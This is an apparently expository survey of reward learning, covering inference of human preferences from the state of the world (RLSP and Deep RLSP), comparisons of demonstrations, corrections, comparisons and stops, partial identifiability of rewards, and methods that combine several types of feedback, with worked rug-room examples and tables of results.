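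Listing every possible past is feasible only in the smallest cases. If Alice has five actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. RLSP avoids this with dynamic programming, which reuses the results for shared parts of the sequences. It first works backwards from the present to compute Alice's policy and the features she would go on to collect from each state. It then works forwards from the starting state. For each state at each step, it keeps the probability of arriving there and a running sum of the gradient over all the ways of arriving, weighted by their probabilities. At s₀, it divides the sum by the probability to get the gradient.

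In the rug room, a guess of w = 0 predicts an average of 5.3 rug cells over three trips, but a clean rug implies none, so the algorithm raises w. At w = 3, it still predicts 0.11 cells, so it raises w a little further. Without a prior, w would keep growing, because a larger penalty always makes a clean rug slightly more likely. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which pulls the weights back towards its mean. If the prior for w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the algorithm settles at about w = 1.53, which is enough to make the detour the better path.

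### Combining the result with a stated task

A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would often do nothing, because the observed state usually scores highest. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". To get the robot to do something useful, Shah and colleagues add the reward that Alice specifies for the task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

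The constant λ sets the weight on the stated task. Suppose the owner tells the robot the value of the goal and the penalty for each step but forgets to mention the rug. With λ = 1 and the inferred w of 1.53, the direct path across the rug is worth 0.93 and the detour 2, so the robot takes the detour. Once λ exceeds about 1.5, saving two steps outweighs the penalty for crossing the rug, and the robot takes the direct path.

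The inferred and stated rewards will often conflict, because people usually give a robot a task to change something. If the owner asks the robot to roll up the rug and put it away, the inferred reward may penalise this because the rug has always lain flat. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior for θ on the stated reward. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, with some evidence that adding them was slightly more robust. Centring the prior this way also has a conceptual flaw, because it assumes that Alice's reward is probably close to the stated one. If she has arranged the world to her liking and now asks for a change, the stated reward will differ from her actual reward in a predictable way.

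They suggest separating the task Alice was pursuing from the conditions she respected, such as not breaking vases, and passing on only the conditions. The rug calculation did this by hand, since it used only w from the owner's past. A robot might be able to do it by comparing several people who had different tasks but respected the same conditions, though the researchers did not test this. They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask what she wants. Shah's dissertation similarly treats the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot updates as it interacts with her.

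### What the test environments showed

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds with hand-written features and known dynamics. In most of these worlds, the stated reward left out something Alice cared about. They compared RLSP with following the stated reward alone and with two methods for avoiding side effects. One penalises any change from the initial state's features. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that leave fewer states reachable than doing nothing would.

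| Test | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collecting apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, whole task stated | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
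| Batteries, part of the task stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train example shows why the robot needs to know the dynamics. The train moves by itself, so its position isn't evidence of what Alice wants, and RLSP gives that position no weight. The robot that penalises any change immediately breaks the train to stop it moving.

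In the apple test, the stated reward was zero, and the only clue was that a basket that once held no apples now held two. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and began to harvest them. So the robot can learn tasks as well as things to avoid. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because the robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

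In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the evidence fit the two preferences almost equally well. The error did no harm here, since putting the remaining battery in the train satisfied both. In another house, a robot that had learned a negative reward for batteries might throw them away.

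RLSP failed when the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was almost no evidence of her preferences. The robot inferred a weight near zero and broke the vase on the way to its own goal. The two side-effect penalties avoided this failure because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

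These results show that the mechanism works in cases the researchers designed to illustrate it. The researchers also tuned λ for each method against the true reward, which a robot in a real house would not have.

### How long people have been there

In the tests above, the robot knew Alice's starting state. Shah and colleagues repeated them with a robot that treated every starting state as equally likely. RLSP then usually learned smaller weights, because it also had to account for pasts in which Alice never came near the vase or in which the apples were already in the basket. The robot still behaved well, and it now also avoided the distant vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she had avoided it.

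The robot also has to assume a value for T, the length of the past. The table shows how the assumed number of trips changes the robot's conclusion in the rug room. A marked rug is one the owner has crossed at least once.

| Assumed trips | Probability of w = 3 if the rug is clean | Probability of w = 3 if the rug is marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.892 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.050 |
| 10 | More than 0.999 | 0.142 |
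| 100 | More than 0.999 | 0.456 |

When the assumed past is longer, a clean rug is stronger evidence that the owner minds it being walked on. A marked rug is weaker evidence that the owner doesn't mind, because even an owner who does will probably cross it at least once in 100 trips.

Shah and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. When RLSP assumed too short a past, it learned little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, she must have cared little about apples. With the batteries, a past of 100 steps implied that she had waited until the 98th to put one in the train, which very few reward functions would explain. At worst, RLSP performed about as well as following the stated reward alone. Shah and colleagues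 warn that this may not hold outside their grids, because people make long plans and the robot may see only part of one. A robot that arrives while the owner is painting the walls could infer that the owner wants the furniture kept under sheets.

### Learned dynamics and continuous control

RLSP's dynamic programming needs a world small enough to enumerate every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with neural networks that simulate backwards. One network takes a state and predicts the action that led to it. Another takes the state and that action and predicts the previous state. The method, Deep RLSP, alternates between them to sample a plausible past. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using a policy trained on the current reward weights, and subtracts the forward feature counts from the backward ones to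 update the weights. If the observed vase is intact but the current weights favour breaking it, the backward run contains an intact vase and the forward run a broken one, so the update lowers the reward for breaking it.

The method still needs a simulator, but it learns its features by compressing states and reconstructing them. The reward remains linear in these features because a neural network trained from a single state to produce both the features and the reward could give a high reward to that exact state and none to any other.

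Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with continuous movements. They trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. The table shows the average true reward over three training runs. "Average features" rewards the robot for resembling the observed states, regardless of how they came about. GAIL, an imitation method, also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed.

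| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Average features, 10 states | GAIL, 10 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

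Reaching about half the expert's score from ten snapshots of a running cheetah is impressive, but simulating the past can't fully explain the result, because averaging the features did much better on running backwards. Each state includes the speed of the joints, so a single snapshot already shows that the cheetah is running and in which direction.

The simulated past mattered more for less obvious skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, while averaging the features did not. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP came close to the original jump only with 50 states. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos, because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive. They also found the backward models hard to train and could simulate at most ten steps into the past before errors built up. Ten steps is a very short history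 compared with the years in which people shape a home, so these experiments are closer to learning from a few frames of a demonstration than from a room that somebody has lived in.

### Accidents, neglect and other people

The states people leave behind do not always reflect what they want. A rug may be clean because someone vacuumed it yesterday. In the rug calculation, a one-in-ten chance that someone removed any marks lowers the probability of w = 3 from 0.998 to 0.904, the same effect as a one-in-ten chance that the house was empty. Vacuuming would suggest that somebody values a clean rug, but the robot can use this evidence only if its model includes vacuuming as something people do.

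A robot can mistake neglect for preference. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is little evidence of how clean he wants the room, but a robot that ignores how much time cleaning takes could conclude that he likes it messy. Similarly, a robot that ignores the effort of pushing it away could wrongly conclude that an owner who lets it cross the rug doesn't mind.

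Both versions of RLSP also assume that one person shaped the world. Suppose the owner and a flatmate each made three trips, the robot knows that the flatmate doesn't mind the rug, and the rug is marked. The flatmate almost certainly marked it, so the probability that the owner has w = 3 should stay at 0.500. A robot that attributed all six trips to the owner would lower that probability to 0.094. Lindner and colleagues expect settings with many people to require new algorithms, because each person also has to adjust to what the others do.

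Some preferences leave no such evidence because nobody had to act to satisfy them. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, consider the problem minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

### Little direct follow-up

RLSP appears to have no direct successor from 2024 to 2026. In psychology, *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews how people draw social information from the physical world. The closest work in robotics and research on AI agents uses the state of the world as evidence, but it does not simulate a past or infer a reward function.

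Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, studied robots that put objects away according to a user's habits. They had 72 people arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges and other storage places. Their method, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4, was given five earlier arrangements by the same person and the current, partly filled one. It put 59% of the new objects where the person had put them. A method that used only the current arrangement placed 37% correctly in familiar settings, but it also lacked a large language model, so the extra arrangements may not explain the whole gap. People varied their own arrangements more than the rule-based users in earlier data sets did, which limits how much a robot can learn from any one arrangement. A single stray object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could lead the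 language-model method to infer the wrong habits.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether language-model agents discover unstated requirements by inspecting their environment. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files without a backup. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. This figure doesn't show how often agents miss such requirements in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-pro.

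## How much each type of feedback narrows down the reward

In the rug room, a clean rug raised the probability of w = 3 to 0.998, an early stop to 0.991 and a comparison to 0.892. These figures don't establish a general ranking of the types of feedback, because they depend on β and on the assumption that w is either 0 or 3. Larian and colleagues compared four types on equal terms by assuming that the person never makes a mistake and that any combination of weights is possible.

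### The size of the feasible region

If the person is perfectly rational, feedback implies inequalities between the rewards of trajectories, and the number of inequalities depends on the type of feedback. A comparison or a stop gives one. So does a correction, which Larian and colleagues model as an improvement with only two paths in the choice set. A demonstration gives many, because in every state it passes through, the demonstrated action must be at least as good as each alternative.

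The volume of the feasible reward region then measures how much remains unknown. Doubling every weight doesn't change which inequalities hold, so Larian and colleagues count only weight vectors of length 1 or less. With two features, these vectors fill a disk, and each inequality rules out the half of the disk on one side of a line through the centre.

Suppose the robot in the rug room has to reach the goal by the direct path, the 6-step detour or the 8-step detour. It has to learn the penalty for a step, c, and the penalty for a rug cell, w, either of which could be negative. The true values are c = 1 and w = 3. Every path reaches the goal, so the goal's value cancels when the paths are compared.

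| Feedback | What it implies | Share of the disk left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, 6-step detour over direct path | w ≥ c | 50% |
| One demonstration of the 6-step detour | w ≥ c and c ≥ 0 | 12.5% |
| All three possible comparisons | w ≥ 2c and c ≥ 0 | 7.4% |

One demonstration narrows the region far more than one comparison. But a perfectly rational owner will demonstrate the same detour every time, so repeated demonstrations add no information. Comparisons can narrow the region further because the owner also ranks the two paths they would never take.

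### Five queries and unlimited data

Larian and colleagues found the same reversal. In a small grid world with two features, they repeatedly drew five random pieces of feedback of each type. Demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

However, comparisons did not overtake demonstrations in their experiments. When they varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, demonstrations left the smallest region every time, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at much larger regions. The claim that comparisons eventually do better therefore rests on the theoretical limit. Counting queries also favours demonstrations, since carrying out a whole task usually takes more effort than picking one of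 two options.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with a Boltzmann-rational person instead of a perfect one. Their robot asked for whichever type of feedback had the highest expected information gain. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Their rug world also covers two types of feedback that Larian and colleagues left out. An instruction to avoid the rug and the sight of an untouched rug each narrowed the reward about as much as a correction did.

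### Why comparisons win in the limit

Larian and colleagues prove three propositions, each weighing comparisons against one other type of feedback. In each case, they show that every inequality from the other type could also come from some comparison, so unlimited comparisons leave a region that is no larger. They then look for a comparison that the other type can't reproduce.

Demonstrations only compare an optimal trajectory with alternatives from the same starting state, so they never rank two suboptimal trajectories, such as the direct path and the 8-step detour.

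A correction can rank two suboptimal trajectories, but only if they start in the same state, because the person is changing a run that is already under way. A comparison can also rank runs that start in different states, such as one that began in the kitchen and one that began in the hall. Comparisons lose this advantage if there is only one starting state. In the rug room, unlimited corrections would leave the same 7.4% as unlimited comparisons.

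A stop is even more limited. The halted run and the planned run are identical until the robot stops. After that, the halted run repeats the features of the state where the robot stopped, while the planned run collects the features along the rest of the plan. The two runs therefore differ only in features that occur on the planned trajectory. If only the detour passes a sleeping dog, no stop on the direct path can show whether the owner minds the robot disturbing it.

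This limit applies to a single trajectory, and stops on many trajectories could together involve every feature. To show that comparisons still reveal more, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one ranking doesn't follow from all the stops together. The rug room satisfies this assumption. If the goal gives a reward of 8, the owner would stop the robot on the direct path before it reaches the rug, but would let it finish the 6-step detour. A reward function that gives 0 for the goal and the rug and −1 for each step is consistent with every stop this owner would make, yet it ranks the direct path above the detour and standing still above both. Runs that nobody stops would rule out this reward function, but Larian and colleagues don't count those as evidence.

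The propositions depend on a broad definition of comparisons. Larian and colleagues assume that the person can compare any two trajectories that could arise in the environment, so comparisons include the other types of feedback almost by definition. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about 550 billion pairs of them. Nobody could compare that many pairs, and some would be hard to compare. For example, to compare a run that starts in the kitchen with one that starts in the hall, a person has to separate how well the robot behaved from how far it had to go.

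A robot doesn't need all the pairs, though. In the rug room, it can reach 7.4% with just two comparisons, one preferring the 6-step detour to the 8-step detour and the other preferring the 8-step detour to the direct path. How much the robot learns from comparisons in practice therefore depends on who chooses the pairs.

### What a smaller region is worth

A smaller region doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour. In the rug room, the 6-step detour is the best path whenever w ≥ c and c ≥ 0, so the extra comparisons don't change what the robot does as long as that detour is open. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) shows this in general. It defines a policy's behavioural equivalence class as the set of weights that make the policy optimal in a given environment. A robot that plans with almost any weights in this class loses no true reward in that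 environment.

The exceptions are degenerate reward functions. Setting every weight to zero satisfies all the inequalities but gives the robot no reason to prefer the right path to any other. Kim and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to require that actions nobody demonstrated be strictly worse than the demonstrated ones. The other is to pick, from the feasible region, the reward function that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

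The extra comparisons matter when the environment changes, for example if someone blocks the 6-step detour. A robot trained only on demonstrations may have learned c = 1 and w = 1.5, which fits all of them. Excluding the reward for reaching the goal, it values the direct path at −7 and the 8-step detour at −8, so it crosses the rug. The true values are −10 and −8, so its regret is 2. A robot that had learned w ≥ 2c would have taken the longer detour.

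### One environment may not be enough

Sometimes no amount of feedback from one environment could have prevented such a mistake. Suppose the first room has only the direct path and the 6-step detour. The detour has two more steps and two fewer rug cells, so its advantage is 2w − 2c. This is 4 with the true values, c = 1 and w = 3, but also with c = 3 and w = 5. As long as the robot always reaches the goal, the owner's choices in this room would be the same in both cases, even if the owner made occasional mistakes.

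In a second room, the only detour takes 8 steps. Its advantage over the direct path is 2w − 4c, which is 2 with the true values and −2 with c = 3 and w = 5. A robot that learned the latter values in the first room would therefore walk over the rug in the second.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when the second environment allows a difference in features between two trajectories that no combination of the differences possible in the first environment can produce. Some change to the weights then has no effect in the first environment but matters in the second. In the example, that change is to raise c and w by the same amount. A large enough change of this kind reverses a preference in the second environment, but the new weights still fit all possible feedback from the first.

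Two grid worlds illustrate the problem. They have the same true reward and the same two features, shown as white and grey cells, and differ only in layout and the position of the final cell. Every reward function that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first world also fits those in the second, but some that fit those in the second don't fit those in the first. A robot taught in the first world can therefore use what it learned in both, while a robot taught in the second may fail in the first.

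To check whether this pair was typical, they sampled 200 layouts of six cells each. Some layouts reduced the feasible region to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger one. They calculated these regions from demonstrations alone, so comparisons in the same layouts might have narrowed them further.

### Choosing environments and questions

If environments differ in what they reveal about the reward, a teacher should choose them carefully. Brown and Niekum had already treated the choice of demonstrations as a set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. In their version, the items are the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class, and each demonstration covers some of them.

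Larian and colleagues' method, hierarchical set cover optimal teaching (HSCOT), extends this to several environments and four types of feedback. It lists every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could give. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Finally, it selects pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

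The experiments compared HSCOT with uniform teaching, a baseline that used the same amount of feedback but drew it at random across the environments. One experiment used a 6 × 6 grid world and the other used a grid with lava. Each had 50 generated environments with the same true reward and different layouts, 10 of which were held out for testing. The whole procedure was repeated with 10 random seeds.

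With each of the four feedback types, HSCOT reduced regret in the held-out environments to zero in the plain grid world and close to zero in the lava grid. Uniform teaching left more regret in every case and covered only a small fraction of the inequalities. In the lava grid, HSCOT needed an average of 5.5 environments to cover the inequalities with demonstrations, 6.9 with corrections, 7.5 with comparisons and 12.0 with stops, which fits the finding that each stop reveals little.

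Under uniform teaching in the lava grid, however, stops led to less regret than comparisons. The true reward was −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for each unit of distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step, so avoiding lava mattered most. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, so they gave information about the most important weight. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave information about less important weights. The volume of the feasible region doesn't capture this difference, because it treats all directions in weight space as equally important.

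Stops had an advantage because the comparisons were chosen at random. When Larian and colleagues mapped the results of HSCOT for all 50 lava environments, the average regret was zero with well-chosen comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and 0.188 with stops.

HSCOT is a teaching method, so it needs a teacher who already knows the true weights and how every training environment works. A person who could write down the weights wouldn't need to teach them, so the results are best read as a measure of how little feedback could be enough. The feedback was also simulated and free of mistakes. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner instead picks or modifies environments to identify the reward as quickly as possible from an expert's demonstrations, so nobody has to know the weights beforehand.

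Baur and colleagues did not assume that people give perfect feedback, and they found differences between feedback types that a single volume would not show. On a grid with traps, demonstrations left little uncertainty about the reward along the expert's path but a lot elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave a high reward to cells that the robot only passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. No single type produced the best policies in all six test environments.

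### Changes that unlimited data can't detect

The results so far assume a linear reward with a short list of features. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) instead let the reward be any function of a state, an action and the next state. A reward function is partially identifiable if several candidates fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. For each type of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

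Potential shaping is the best-known reward change that some types of feedback cannot detect. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose, with no discounting, that the robot earns 5 extra points for entering the cell beside the goal and loses 5 on leaving it. Every trip to the goal has the same total as before, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete trips can reveal the change. Comparisons of partial runs can, because a run that ends on the cell beside the goal keeps the 5 points.

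Skalse and colleagues identify another change to the reward that matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the floor is wet, and a step forward lands on bare floor half the time and on the rug half the time. The step's average reward is −1.5 whether the floor gives 0 and the rug −3, or the reverse. The owner controls the step but not where it lands, so demonstrations would be the same under either reward. Comparing a run that landed on the rug with one that landed on the floor could show which reward is right.

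The table summarises their main results for data from a single environment.

| Unlimited data | Changes it can't detect | Enough to find the best policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping, and shifting reward between chance outcomes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping that is equal for all starting states, and changes in places the robot can't reach | Yes |
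| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of partial trajectories | Changes to transitions that can't happen | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of partial trajectories | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of rewards and the zero point | Not always |

The last two rows show that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. With a step cost of 1, an error-free owner prefers the 6-step detour to the direct path whether w is 1.5 or 3. At β = 1, an owner who makes mistakes picks the detour 73% of the time if w = 1.5 and 98% of the time if w = 3, so the frequency of the mistakes shows how strong the preference is. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula and the system sees enough answers to the same question to measure how often mistakes occur.

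A robot that knows how outcomes rank, but not how strongly one is preferred to another, can't weigh risks. Suppose a shortcut leads half the time to the best of three outcomes and half the time to the worst, while the safe route always leads to the middle one. If the outcomes are worth 4, 2 and −2, the shortcut averages 1, so the safe route is better. If the middle outcome is worth only 0.5, the shortcut is better, although the ranking hasn't changed.

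*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better poem. Two users may agree on both judgements but disagree about which prompt matters more. They compare the answers identically but prefer different models, so no method that uses only those comparisons can pick the right model for each user.

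### When the environment changes

Most of this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the data came from, as the last column of the table shows, but it can cause trouble as soon as the environment changes. In the wet-floor example, once the floor dries and the robot can choose where it lands, it goes round the rug under one of the two reward functions and across it under the other.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward functions inferred from optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They proved that if the dynamics change even slightly in a single state, a reward function that fits the original data perfectly can be as wrong as possible in the new environment by their measure, which tracks worst-case regret.

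The same holds if only the discount factor changes. Consider an agent that can reach its destination directly or through a middle state. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before. With a discount factor of 0.89, the route through the middle state gains 10, which may be enough to make the agent take it.

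These are worst cases. Few people have preferences in which a gain of 900 is immediately followed by a loss of 1,000, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards would make such a candidate unlikely. The result for changed dynamics also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't be shifted between chance outcomes. Potential shaping is harder to exclude. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, and finds that demonstrations in a fixed environment still don't rule out potential shaping or any change to the reward in places the demonstrator never visits.

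Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two types of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, if each type reveals a change in the reward that the other doesn't. They add that within one environment, most types miss much the same changes, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

A robot can also plan with the ambiguity in mind. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes how to measure how much the ambiguity can reduce performance in a given application, and how to choose the option with the best worst-case performance across the reward functions that are still feasible. This limits the possible loss, but it can't replace the missing evidence. In the second rug room, a robot that can't tell c = 1 and w = 3 from c = 3 and w = 5 risks a regret of 2 whichever path it picks,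 and a single error-free comparison in that room would show it which path is better.

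## Training one reward model on several types of feedback

A robot that lives with people will get several types of feedback about the same preferences. Its owner might demonstrate a route on the first day, push the robot aside a week later and switch it off the week after that. Jeon and colleagues combine such evidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c)))

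Here cᵢ is the i-th piece of feedback, and the sum runs over every option c in its choice set. Each piece has its own choice set, grounding ψᵢ and rationality coefficient βᵢ, so a clumsy push can count for less than a careful comparison.

Suppose the rug's owner picks the detour over the direct path in a comparison and later says "avoid the rug". With β = 1, the comparison multiplies the odds of w = 3 over w = 0 by 8.2, and the instruction multiplies them by 5.0. Together they multiply the odds by 41.6, so the probability of w = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.977.

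Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, meaning that if the robot already knew the reward, seeing one choice would not help it predict another. If the owner wrongly believed on both occasions that the robot's wheels were muddy, the formula would count one mistake twice. The same would happen if a designer forgot the furniture in every room.

Jeon and colleagues illustrated the method with a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A hand-written proxy reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest produced bad paths in two new environments. After one improvement and one comparison, every remaining set of weights gave the best path in all four environments. This is only an illustration, because the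 researchers chose the feedback themselves and assumed it contained no mistakes.

A second type of feedback helps most when it resolves an ambiguity left by the first, which is why Ngui and colleagues designed their system, FERRET, to learn from both pushes and scene edits. Larian and colleagues also combined well-chosen demonstrations with one other type of feedback, which brought regret in new layouts close to zero. But a single type had already done about as well, so combining types could have improved the results only slightly.

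### Choosing which type to ask for

If the robot can ask for feedback, it can choose the type as well as the question. Jeon and colleagues' rule picks the option with the highest expected information gain, and they note that it could also account for the person's time.

For example, suppose the goal is worth either 8 or 3 and w is either 0 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can ask for a demonstration, where the owner chooses among the direct path, the detour and standing still, or for a comparison of any two of these. The table gives the expected information gain in bits.

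| β | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Very large | 1.50 | 1.00 |

With a careful owner, the robot should start by asking for a demonstration. If the owner demonstrates standing still, a robot that assumes a very large β learns that the goal is worth 3 but learns nothing about w. Repeating the demonstration would add no information, but asking the owner to compare the direct path with the detour would determine w.

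Jeon and colleagues ran experiments that favoured the same order, using grid worlds where the reward depended on each cell's colour. They simplified the rule by treating answers as error-free and picking the question expected to leave the fewest reward functions still possible. Over ten questions, a robot that could ask for both types ended with lower regret in new grids than one that asked only for demonstrations. It also reached that level of regret in fewer questions than one that asked only for comparisons.

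The first row of the table shows why this order does not always hold. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the information gain at different values of β and found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when the person makes many mistakes, even if β is the same for both. A careless demonstrator may pick any of a large number of trajectories, many of which provide little information about the reward. The robot can leave those trajectories out of a comparison.

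In practice, β also differs between types of feedback, because carrying out a task is usually harder than judging one. A robot that assumes β = 1 for every type can therefore request the wrong type and misinterpret the answer. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and using the correct values to choose the questions made a large difference. In another simulation, β = 1 was too high for every type, and using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more.

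The researchers also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from a person's feedback on the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two types of feedback. The method needs people to act on a reward function they are given, which may be difficult outside an experiment. It also ignores how long each type of feedback takes.

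Within a type of feedback, a good question must also be one the person can answer. *DemPref*, a method from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), starts with demonstrations and then chooses comparisons by weighing how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently the person could give it. Two paths of nearly equal value make a poor question because the person's answer would be nearly random.

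### When the person chooses the type

Independence is harder to defend when the person can choose how to respond, because the type they choose is then evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first chooses a type of feedback Cᵢ and then an option within it. The probability of the first choice is

P(Cᵢ | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | Cᵢ])

where E[r(ξ) | Cᵢ] is the average reward of the trajectories the person would bring about with that type, and β₀ measures how well they choose between types.

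In the rug room, this can let the robot learn about the goal from a push. Suppose again that the goal is worth 8 or 3 and w is 0 or 3. After the robot's first step, the owner pushes it onto the detour. If pushing were the only way to intervene, the push would give no information about the goal's value, since the robot reaches the goal either way. But if the owner could also have switched the robot off, the push suggests that the trip is worth finishing. If the robot treats pushing, switching it off and doing nothing as a single choice set with β = 1, its probability that the goal is worth 8 rises from 0.5 to 0.853.

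Jeon and colleagues tested the two-stage model with a simulated person in a grid with lava. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the sensible choice. In another, a correction was better. In both cases, a robot that accounted for the type of feedback the person did not use learned more about the reward, and its advantage in new layouts grew with β₀.

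When the simulated person picked the feedback type at random (β₀ = 0), a robot that treated the choice of type as evidence about the reward had much higher regret than one that ignored it. When the person chose with at least moderate care, a wrong guess about β₀ changed the robot's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption that the choice is informative for people who seem to choose the type poorly.

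### Comparing what people did with altered versions of it

Calculating the product exactly often requires a sum over a vast choice set, and most robot methods that use it also need a list of features. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid both by training neural networks to score what the person did above slightly altered versions of it. The altered versions come from

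ξ̃ = ξ + Mλ

where ξ is the person's trajectory, λ is random noise and the matrix M smooths the noise along the path, much as Bajcsy and colleagues spread a push. The three types of feedback then become pairs of trajectories:

- For a demonstration, the network should score the person's trajectory above each altered version.
- For a correction, it should score the corrected stretch above the robot's original stretch and above altered versions of the correction.
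- For a comparison, it should score the chosen trajectory above the rejected one. It uses no altered versions here, because the better of two trajectories may still be bad.

Each pair contributes a loss from the two-option Boltzmann formula, and training minimises the sum of the losses. Because the losses are logarithms of probabilities, adding them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. The designer decides how many altered versions of a demonstration to generate, and a demonstration with twenty altered versions contributes as many pairs as twenty comparisons. Baur and colleagues object that design choices like this one, rather than the evidence, determine how much each type of feedback counts.

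The altered versions are also a narrow choice set. For the detour in the rug room, they might include paths that cross the corner of the rug but not the option of standing still, so the network would learn little about whether reaching the goal is worth the walk. If the owner pushes the robot too far, onto the 8-step detour, the network learns to prefer that path to similar but shorter ones.

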